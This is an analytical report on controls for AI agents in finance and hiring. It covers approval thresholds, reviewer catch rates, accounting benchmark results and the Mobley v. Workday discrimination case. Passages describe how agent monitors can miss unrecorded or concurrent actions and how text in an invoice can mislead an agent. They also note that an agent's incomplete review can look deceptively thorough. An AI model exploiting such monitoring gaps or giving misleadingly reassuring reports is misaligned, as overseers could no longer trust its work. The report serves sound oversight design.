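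Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that keep a history of an agent's actions and block forbidden combinations. These systems can work only if the monitoring software receives a record of every relevant action. A monitor in Oracle can't block a payment based on a change in SAP that it has no record of. One of the systems, Bounded Agents, also depends on the software deciding requests one at a time. If the software simultaneously handled an agent's requests to change a supplier's bank account and to pay that supplier, it might approve each request before the other appeared in the history.

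Even a perfect history would not have prevented the losses in PwC's example unless someone had first written a rule comparing commissions with profits.

### Different models or a human approver

Using one model to prepare transactions and another to check them should reduce shared errors, but a company can't assume it will. The same misleading email might lead both models to make the same mistake. A company could test for this by giving both agents the same 200 invoices with known errors. If each agent missed 10 and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same invoice less than once on average. If they missed 8 of the same invoices, the second agent would have reduced undetected errors only from 10 to 8.

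Giving the checking agent different evidence may help more than changing its model. If it had to start from the warehouse receipt, it would be less likely to repeat a mistake based on the supplier's email. The ordinary three-way match already checks against the receipt without a language model. Customers may have little choice of model when the agent comes with the software suite. KPMG suggests asking whether a vendor's agents all use the same model.

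The simplest remedy is to require a person's approval at one fixed point. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends explicit approval before an agent commits to an irreversible or high-value transaction. For a supplier invoice, that point would be the release of the payment, and the approver should be someone who neither requested the purchase nor configured the agent. For payroll, it could be any change to a bank account.

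This would give a company a chance to stop most of the frauds described above, because each depends on money leaving the company. It also takes much less work than approving every step. But the approver needs to see the receipt or contract itself, because if the agent that prepared the payment also writes the only summary the approver reads, one agent is again working for both the clerk and the manager.

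A fixed approval step for payments does not cover journal entries, and an accrual can misstate profit without any money moving. Companies would need a separate approval step for large entries before they post. Most companies would do better to start with a human approver at both steps and a combined check on each ambient agent than with a second model.

### Disclosed control failures

No known company filing ties a material weakness to an agent's or a bot's access. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) covers 3,307 annual reports for financial years ending up to June 2025, of which 238 disclosed at least one material weakness. None of the themes it identifies or the disclosures it quotes mentions an agent or a bot. The closest disclosure came from a company that reported weak automated controls in the tools it used to import data from outside processors.

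This is weak evidence that agents are safe. The study ends before Oracle and SAP released most of the finance agents they now sell. Filings also tend to describe problems in general terms. In 2025, 58 per cent of the companies with a material weakness cited problems with IT, software, security or access, up from 31 per cent in 2021. A problem with an agent that has too many permissions could easily be included in that category. Companies don't have to report smaller conflicts as material weaknesses.

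Other figures are even less specific. *Financial restatements drop 18%* (Hood, 2026) reports that restatements of company accounts fell in 2025, but the count doesn't separate companies that use agents from those that don't. *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports a survey in which 26 per cent of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or people outside the company. The survey covered AI output in general, so it doesn't show how many of those errors better separation of duties would have stopped.

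## Whether human approval catches an agent's mistakes

SAP and Workday rely on a company's existing approvers to stop an agent's mistakes. COSO and the audit firms want more controls, but many of these also leave the final check to a person, such as the clerk who receives the matches an agent wasn't confident enough to post. Both groups therefore assume that people will notice when an agent is wrong.

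### Review time and the confidence threshold

In a hypothetical example, an agent processes 10,000 invoices a month and gets 200 wrong. The company's confidence threshold sends 1,500 invoices to reviewers, including 140 of the wrong ones. The reviewers catch 98 of those 140 (70 per cent) and miss 42. The other 60 never reach them, so 102 wrong invoices go through.

The finance chief then sets a stricter threshold but doesn't hire more reviewers. The team now receives 3,000 invoices, including 180 wrong ones. If it has 50 hours a month for this work, it can spend one minute on each invoice instead of two, and it catches only half of the errors.

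| | First threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices sent to reviewers | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong invoices among them | 140 | 180 |
| Share of those caught | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong invoices caught | 98 | 90 |
| Wrong invoices that reviewers miss | 42 | 90 |
| Wrong invoices that nobody reviews | 60 | 20 |
| Errors remaining | 102 | 110 |

The company has doubled the number of invoices it reviews and ended up with more errors. In general,

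errors remaining = W − F × c

where W is the number of wrong invoices, F is the number of those that reach a reviewer, and c is the share of F that reviewers catch. The stricter threshold is an improvement only if c stays above 98/180, or about 54 per cent. The error rate therefore depends on how much reviewers can handle as well as on the threshold.

If the company hired enough people to keep catching 70 per cent, 74 errors would remain, and it would have doubled its review hours to remove 28 more. The extra hours catch fewer errors because the agent was more confident about the extra invoices, and only about 1 in 38 of them was wrong, compared with 1 in 11 of the first 1,500. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, found the same pattern in simulations of software that accepts or rejects clear cases and sends people the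 ambiguous ones. Beyond a certain point, more human review made little difference.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. By default, the simulation assumes that the AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors it flags. Lowering either rate to 60 per cent left 17 jurisdictions able to reach an error target by reviewing only the AI's flags. When staff also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors the AI missed, the number rose to 24 or 25. These results depend on assumed rates, but they suggest that a company could gain as much from better reviewers as from a better agent.

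The invoice example also assumes an effective threshold, with 15 per cent of the invoices containing 70 per cent of the errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit from this kind of sorting in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They gave both GPT-5-mini and people recruited online 1,586 questions, on subjects from general knowledge to spotting deception, and used the human answer where the model's confidence was low. The model alone was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the combination 69.3 per cent.

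The gain was small partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People could also help on few questions, since they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent. None of the questions concerned accounting, the participants weren't specialists, and GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025. An accountant checking a familiar supplier should do better. But if an invoice agent's confidence were equally uninformative, the 1,500 invoices sent to reviewers would be no better than a random sample and would contain only 30 of the 200 errors. Reviewers who caught 70 per cent of those 30 would leave 179 of the 200 errors uncaught.

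### How accurate agents are at accounting

Models are now good at deciding which account a single transaction belongs to. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports a test in which leading models did better than outsourced accountants on the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants scored the results. The test included accounting software that Digits sells, so the company has an interest in the outcome, but the result is plausible for such a repetitive task.

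Human review can also add errors. If reviewers in the invoice example wrongly changed 1 per cent of the 1,360 correct invoices sent to them, they would create about 14 new mistakes while catching 98 old ones.

Accuracy falls on longer work. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, reported in August that the best of 42 models scored 84.2 per cent on its accounting benchmark (*Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, 2026). In April, ERP News reported that models scored over 90 per cent on the benchmark's classification and journal questions but about 50 per cent on month-end close. The benchmark consists of 101 separate questions, according to DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks*, so an error in one doesn't affect the next.

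Errors in a company's books carry forward. Penrose, a New York research team, tested this in 2025 with AccountingBench, in which models closed a real software company's books for each month of a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of a human accountant's after the first month. The results then got worse, so a reviewer who checked only the first month would have trusted the models too much.

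*Finch* (2025) tested agents on 172 finance and accounting workflows drawn from real companies' emails and spreadsheets. GPT 5.1 Pro spent an average of 16.8 minutes on each workflow and passed 38.4 per cent of them.

The most detailed recent test is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which the data company Mercor built with the finance software company Ramp. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies at month-end. In a typical task, an agent has to find and read seven or eight files, then reconcile accounts, post entries, explain a variance or calculate an accrual. Each answer is marked on about 14 yes-or-no points. Nine models each attempted every task eight times.

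Claude Fable 5 did best, with 56.4 per cent of the points. It completed a smaller share of the tasks, because an answer that earns 12 of 14 points still contains mistakes that somebody has to fix. No model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. The most any model got completely right at least once was 21.5 per cent, and on 93 of the 160 tasks, no model ever got everything right. Seeing an agent complete a task correctly once therefore gives a company little assurance about the next attempt.

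These figures don't show how often an agent would get an ordinary invoice wrong. Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had scored badly, and excluded any that required help from a person. Newer models have also come out since the July 2026 test. The benchmark's leaderboard page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, lists a top score of 71.5 per cent on 100 tasks, which isn't directly comparable with the score on 160.

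The type of mistake matters more for reviewers. Experts and a grading model classified 74 failures by the three best models. In most, the agent found the right documents but reasoned badly about them, and none came from misusing a tool. A setup closer to a real accounting product, with extra checks and helper agents, raised the models' scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An approver would have seen an ordinary transfer with a supporting document. To catch the mistake, they would have had to open the document and realise that the donor hadn't written it.

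In another task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs it had paid for clients. The model reported that the ledger and the account agreed because both showed zero. It also found $2,950 of costs with the wrong label. But it missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the firm had wrongly recorded as an expense, which was why the account showed zero. The model had never opened the document that explained how to treat those fees. A manager who checked its totals would have found them correct, and finding the small labelling error might have made the model's review look thorough.

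Different models sometimes made the same mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark both took an incorrect cost variance from the same source and posted it, so a second model reviewing the entry might not have caught the error. Text in an invoice or message can also mislead an agent, whether or not its author intended it to.

### Accountants who work with AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied how accountants use generative AI by surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants who used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept records that were 12 per cent more detailed.

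Neither figure measures errors, since a detailed ledger can still be wrong. The firms had also chosen to use AI, as Choi and Xie note in the trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), so some of the difference may come from the kind of firm that adopts it early. They therefore planned an experiment that would randomly assign 50 accountants to use AI and 50 to work without it. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economics blog, quotes their finding from the pilot that people with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately.

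That is good evidence that an accountant with AI can do better than an accountant alone, but it doesn't show that accountants catch the AI's mistakes. If the software is right more often than the person, the person can improve by agreeing with it every time.

The firms' data are less encouraging about human approval. The software shows a confidence score with each suggestion, and experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* that junior staff more often accepted the output even when the software had marked it as uncertain. MIT Sloan adds that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions for which it suggested differing categories. In a passage that CFO Dive quotes, Choi and Xie write more tentatively that less experienced accountants "may rely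 on the AI even when its confidence is low".

The threshold routes the hardest cases to the exception queue. A company that assigns this queue to junior staff because the work looks routine is therefore giving those cases to the people most likely to accept the agent's answer. Experienced accountants also seem to be selective about which tasks they use AI for. In Choi and Xie's data, they used it more for categorising transactions and less for accruals. Benchek and colleagues found that accruals and their supporting schedules were the hardest category for almost every model.

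Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether people can correct a model. On questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7 per cent. But most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

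Requiring people to check everything is only a partial solution. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. The paper proposes a way of working but doesn't test it. It also distinguishes checking an agent's sources from reading its explanation, which matters because a fluent explanation can contain claims that no document supports.

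A company could show reviewers the invoice and receipt and have them choose an account before they see the agent's choice. The reviewers could then investigate any disagreement. This would take longer than clicking "approve", so it makes more sense for a few hundred difficult items than for all 10,000 invoices.

### People who follow biased hiring advice

Many employers keep a person involved in screening, and Workday says its agent leaves the hiring decision to recruiters. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct biased recommendations. They recruited 575 people online and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by the 528 who gave usable data. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men had similar qualifications, and the fifth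 candidate was clearly unqualified.

Because participants had to choose three, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The researchers could then see whether simulated AI recommendations changed which group people favoured. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, the results were:

| AI recommendations | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
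|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white candidate and one from the other group | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% |
| Moderate preference for the other group | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only candidates from the other group | 9% |

People showed no significant preference without AI recommendations, but closely followed the AI's bias in either direction when they had them. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was extreme, they corrected the recommendations slightly. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions, and previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

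The researchers discarded the 345 trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, about 15 per cent of the total, before their analysis, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When participants took a test of unconscious associations first, some choices shifted by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The participants weren't professional recruiters, and no real job depended on their choices. The candidates were also almost equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. A recruiter might well ignore a recommendation to reject an obviously stronger applicant. Still, large applicant pools contain many similarly qualified people, and even a weak recommendation could decide which of them get interviews.

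Approving one decision at a time is a poor check for bias. Because the candidates were similarly qualified, each participant could defend choosing two white candidates and one Black candidate. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared hundreds of choices. A manager who reviewed each shortlist separately might approve them all without seeing anything wrong.

### Four ways to use reviewers

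A company can have people approve every item, approve only exceptions, check a sample afterwards, or approve transactions that exceed set limits. Approving every item is the most thorough option only if reviewers have enough time. Reviewers who spent two minutes on each of 1,500 exceptions caught 98 errors in 50 hours a month. If they spent the same 50 hours on all 10,000 invoices, they would have 18 seconds for each and would have to catch 49 per cent of all errors to match that result. Approving every item works better for a small number of large transactions.

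Having people approve only the exceptions makes better use of their time, but it misses mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. Companies can reduce this problem by flagging some transactions regardless of the confidence score. In one of COSO's examples, a tool that read discount terms in supplier contracts recorded "no discount" when a contract used a new template. The team then had the software flag every new template. A company could also flag every supplier's first invoice or every change of bank account.

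Sampling afterwards finds few individual errors but can show how many errors the threshold misses. In the invoice example, 60 of the 8,500 invoices that go through without review are wrong. A random sample of 300 would contain about two of them. If an update to the model raised the number of wrong invoices to 600, a sample of the same size would contain about 21, and the company would know that something had changed. The sample needs to be random, because reviewers can't estimate the overall error rate from invoices picked for looking suspicious.

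Limits on how much an agent can pay, and to whom, cap the losses from its errors even if nobody finds them. Suppose an agent may pay up to $1,000 per invoice and $20,000 a day without approval, and only to suppliers the company has paid before, using the same bank account. The agent could still pay the wrong invoices, but it couldn't lose more than $20,000 in a day. The daily limit matters because somebody could get around the invoice limit by splitting a $4,000 invoice into five $800 invoices.

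Whichever method a company uses, it should measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It could add 50 invoices with known mistakes to the review queue, block their payment, and count how many the reviewers find. If they found 35, the catch rate would be about 70 per cent. COSO also recommends tracking how many exceptions are waiting and how long staff take to clear them. A sudden drop in clearance time might mean that reviewers have become more efficient or that they have stopped opening the documents.

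### Journals, payments and rejected applicants

No known trial has compared these four methods on the same transactions, so a company has to choose among them based on how easily it can find and undo each kind of mistake.

For routine journals, a company can reasonably let an agent post small entries without approval. The company can send exceptions to an accountant and check a random sample before the books close, while mistakes are still easy to reverse. Large entries and estimates need approval before posting because they could change the published results and agents do worse on accruals. Accountants still need to compare actual and expected costs at month-end, which is how the missing accrual in COSO's case was caught.

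Payments need more checking before they are made. A person should have the original documents on the screen when approving any large payment, any first payment to a supplier and any payment to a changed bank account, all of which should require approval. An agent could release small payments to established suppliers within a daily limit, since overpayments to them are easier to recover. Checking a sample of completed payments would help the company decide whether to change the limit.

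Mistaken rejections of job applicants are the hardest errors to catch because the company rarely learns of them. A supplier complains when an invoice goes unpaid, but an applicant who receives a standard rejection usually can't tell whether the software ranked them incorrectly. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of hiring systems, but having a recruiter approve each rejection might not help much if the recruiter sees the agent's score first.

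A better arrangement would let software reject applicants without human review only when they fail a fixed requirement, such as holding a nursing licence. For the rest, recruiters could read a random sample of low-ranked applications, without seeing the scores, while the job is still open. Suppose an agent picks 50 of 900 applicants for interview and a recruiter reads a random 50 of the other 850. If the recruiter would have interviewed five of them, the agent has probably passed over about 85 suitable people, and the company can still go back to them.

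A sample of 50 applications wouldn't reliably reveal bias, because it may include only a few people from any one group. The company would also need to compare how often the agent advances applicants from different groups across many jobs. It should do the same for recruiters' final choices, which may repeat any bias in the agent's selections.

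## Whether screening software decides who is hired: Mobley v. Workday

Workday says its screening tools leave the hiring decision to recruiters. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, job applicants argue that software that scores or sorts them takes part in that decision, no matter who makes the final choice. Derek Mobley, who brought the case in February 2023, sued only Workday and not the employers that had rejected him, so the case also tests whether a software company can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring.

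The case has not reached trial. Most rulings so far concern which claims can go ahead, and for those Judge Rita Lin generally had to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

### The plaintiffs' case

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his account. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and he says he was rejected every time. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

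Mobley infers from the hour and speed of the rejection that no person read his application. That is plausible, but a fixed screening question could have rejected him just as quickly without any AI.

His CV doesn't state his race or age, but it lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. Software could infer both from that line. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on data on employers' existing staff, so a company with a mostly young, white workforce would get more staff like them. They repeated this argument on 14 September 2026, when they asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes the argument.

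The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had had this average chance, independently of the others, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would have been

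(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. If his chance each time was half the average, perhaps because he chose popular jobs, the figure rises to about 1 in 50. With so many people applying, some will have very long runs of rejections by bad luck alone. Mobley's record is a good reason to examine the data but can't take its place.

### Workday's case

Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers keep "full control and human oversight". The company says the software compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and that it hasn't trained the software to use or identify race, age or disability.

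This answers a charge of intentional discrimination better than one of disparate impact. Software with no information about applicants' ages can still disadvantage older applicants, for example by favouring skills that mostly recent graduates list.

Workday has also denied that it recommends or screens out applicants. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Workday's own descriptions of its products. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) notes that Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and that one tool labels applicants' skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for the job.

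Workday has a stronger argument when it points to differences among its customers. Each employer chooses whether to turn on the AI features, and recruiters can ignore the results. A "low" label might end an application at a company whose recruiters open only those labeled "strong", but make no difference where nobody looks at the labels.

### How a vendor becomes an employer's agent

The three relevant federal statutes all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex, among other traits), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act. An agent here is a person or company that acts on another's behalf.

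Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. On 12 July 2024 she allowed the disparate-impact claims in the new version to proceed. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview. Lin reasoned that if they delegate that work to Workday, Workday becomes their agent and must obey the same discrimination laws.

The judge gave two examples of vendors that would not be the employer's agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker hasn't helped to choose anyone. Neither has an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Mobley's complaint, by contrast, alleges that Workday's software does more than apply the employer's criteria and is "participating in the decision-making process".

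Workday argued that an employer's agent can't be sued separately. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 decision in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Judge Lin replied that Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and that its customers allegedly control it less closely than they control a supervisor.

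At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers that used it without knowing what it did. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agency liability, no one would be liable in such a case.

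Mobley's second theory was that Workday was an employment agency, which federal law defines as a business that regularly "procures" employees. Lin took procuring to mean finding them. Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and came across Workday only when he applied. Lin dismissed the theory for good because screening people who have already applied isn't the same as finding them. A feature that searches for past applicants who might suit a new job would look more like procurement, but Mobley's complaint didn't describe one.

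The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US regulator for job discrimination, had filed a brief supporting Mobley on both theories, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The EEOC argued that screening and referral are typical work for an employment agency, and that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating so much of the hiring process to it. Lin accepted one of the two arguments.

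The judge also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but awareness isn't enough to prove intent. He may ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence that Workday intended those effects.

### Whether the theory needs the regulator

The EEOC's support has since become less useful. The agency removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025, and in April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Even before that order, the EEOC had never itself sued an employer over its use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The order restricts federal agencies, but private plaintiffs like Mobley can still sue under the statutes.

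Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the agency theory never depended on the EEOC. Congress did not define "agent", and the Supreme Court has held that an undefined term of this kind takes its meaning from common law, the body of rules that judges have built up through earlier cases. Under those rules, an agency relationship has four elements:

- The employer agrees that the vendor will act for it.
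- The vendor acts on the employer's behalf.
- The employer has control over the vendor.
- The vendor agrees, or simply does the work.

Control is the difficult requirement, because an employer can't inspect the rules Workday's software uses to score people. Chang answers that the law requires a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can end the contract, switch off a feature or override a result.

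The plaintiffs therefore have a fairly narrow case to make. They must show that customers have enough control over Workday to make it their agent, but not so much that it merely carries out their orders, as a spreadsheet does. When Workday says that its customers are in full control, it strengthens its defence that it merely carries out orders, but it may also help the plaintiffs show that it is an agent.

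### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim. This lets the plaintiffs notify potential members and invite them to join. An ADEA collective includes only people who choose to join, whereas a typical class action for damages includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.

At this stage, Mobley only had to make a plausible case that the members were similar in a way that mattered to the claim, and Lin did not weigh Workday's evidence against his. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) writes that courts grant such approval almost routinely. Once both sides have gathered their evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to examine the members' similarity more closely and break up the collective.

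The ruling matters more for how Lin defined the group. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". That phrase has three parts:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

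A person with a "low" score could therefore belong to the collective even if a recruiter made the rejection. Lin wrote that participating in a decision covers more than automatic rejection. In her view, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice needn't show that they would have got the job. Those who want damages may have to show more. Lin left the parties to work out whether a "good" or "fair" score also counts as a denial.

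Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and warned that hundreds of millions of people might join the case. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". The 1.1 billion figure, which news reports often repeat, counts applications rather than people and includes those sent to employers that never turned on an AI feature.

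In July 2025 the judge also refused to exclude applicants screened with tools from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025). Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview.

The plaintiffs did not win every ruling. Their request for a class action was due in January 2026, and a week before the deadline their lawyers asked for six more months, blaming Workday for producing documents late. According to Law360's list of events in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin said there was evidence the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" and questioned whether they could handle a class action.

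### Age claims and California law

Workday's most promising legal argument may be that the ADEA gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. The relevant clause bars employers from classifying their "employees" in ways that harm someone's "status as an employee", and an applicant isn't an employee yet. Two federal appeals courts, covering parts of the Midwest and the Southeast, have ruled against applicants on this question. A trial judge in the same district as Mobley ruled the other way in 2017.

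Workday argued that the 2017 ruling lost its basis when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright* (2024), ended the practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The agency here was the EEOC, which has long read the ADEA as protecting applicants. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), she reasoned that the 2017 ruling hadn't depended on deference and that courts may still follow an agency's reading if they find it persuasive. Heather Bussing, a lawyer, thought commentators had made too much of the order, and she sums up its effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

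Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. Lin refused in July because an appeal then would not bring the litigation closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court could still disagree with her later, which would end the federal age claim however strong the evidence. The federal race, sex and disability claims would survive.

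Lin ruled on the state-law claims on 22 June 2026. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act bans discrimination in hiring, and Workday argued that the Act couldn't apply to people who lived in other states and applied for jobs there. Lin let the claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs, runs and controls its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also refused to make Workday's liability depend on whether its customers were liable. Under a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court, a company that carries out hiring work for an employer is liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs could therefore win under California law without first proving a case against each employer.

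In the same order, Lin allowed a disability claim based on indirect signs of illness. Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software can mark people down for medical leave or for gaps in employment that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin struck out a claim over Workday's use of the same tools to hire its own staff because the plaintiffs had added it without her permission.

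### How to measure disparate impact

To make a disparate-impact case, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it and show that the practice caused it. The usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of each group that gets through. Suppose a tool labels applicants for one type of job:

| Age | Applicants | Labelled "strong" or "good" | Selection rate |
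|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 40 and over | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |

The older group's rate is 70 per cent (21/30) of the younger group's. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that treated a ratio below 80 per cent as a sign of adverse impact. The guidelines covered race, sex and ethnicity but not age, although the same calculation works for any group.

The ratio doesn't account for chance. In this example, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if the tool treated both groups alike. If each group had only 20 applicants, and 6 younger and 4 older people got through, the ratio would be lower, at 67 per cent, but chance could easily explain it.

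Combining employers creates another problem. Suppose employer A selects 10 per cent of its applicants and employer B selects half, and neither treats older people differently. Older people mostly apply to A:

| Age | Employer A | Employer B | Both employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |
| 40 and over | 80 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

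The combined ratio is 43 per cent, which looks like severe discrimination even though there was none. An analyst can avoid this error by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results, but this requires detailed data from each employer.

Combined figures can also hide discrimination if a tool favours older people at one company and younger people at another. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) describes Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen out some groups. Lin has said that differences among employers don't defeat the plaintiffs' initial case if the plaintiffs can prove that one common system had a net effect.

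The plaintiffs must also connect the scores to employers' decisions. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people largely followed biased recommendations, but that doesn't prove Workday's customers did. A more direct test would compare applicants just above and just below the line between "good" and "fair" at the same employer. If, say, 20 per cent of those just above the line got interviews and only 8 per cent of those just below it did, recruiters were probably using the label, but if the rates were about equal, it probably mattered little.

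After a plaintiff proves a disparity, the defendant can still win by justifying the practice. In an age case, the justification may be a reasonable factor other than age.

### Workday's filings of 10 November 2026

On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Three features are in dispute:

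- **Candidate Skills Match** compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting.
- **Spotlight** measures how well an application fits the employer's stated requirements.
- **Fetch** finds past applicants who might suit a new job and shows them to recruiters.

Workday says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data (Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore), and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. This is a serious objection to treating the three as one system, because showing that Candidate Skills Match disadvantaged older people would not prove that Fetch did. Lin could respond by separating the features instead of ending the group claims.

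Workday also argues that for the vast majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. In their statements to the court, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature (about 18 per cent of the total) as from nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison weakens any argument that a quick or unexplained rejection must have come from Workday's AI. But it can't show that the features have no effect, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, with or without AI. Testing for an effect would require comparing how often the two sets of employers interviewed similar applicants, including those who never joined the case.

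The largest gap in the plaintiffs' evidence concerns age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. A collective action based on age discrimination would be hard to sustain without an age analysis or an opinion on causation.

An earlier ruling helps explain the gap. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood also report, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, that some customers the plaintiffs approached told them to ask Workday instead. A year earlier, Lin had thought that Workday could probably get the data it needed to notify people, and that graduation years could stand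 in for age.

Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice, which made the results privileged. Workday can therefore keep telling the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs what it found. The plaintiffs have the burden of proof, so the lack of results hurts them more than Workday, though it is not evidence that the tools are fair.

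Reuters reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond to questions about the filings. Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests and the plaintiffs' request for a class action on 9 March 2027.

### What no court has found

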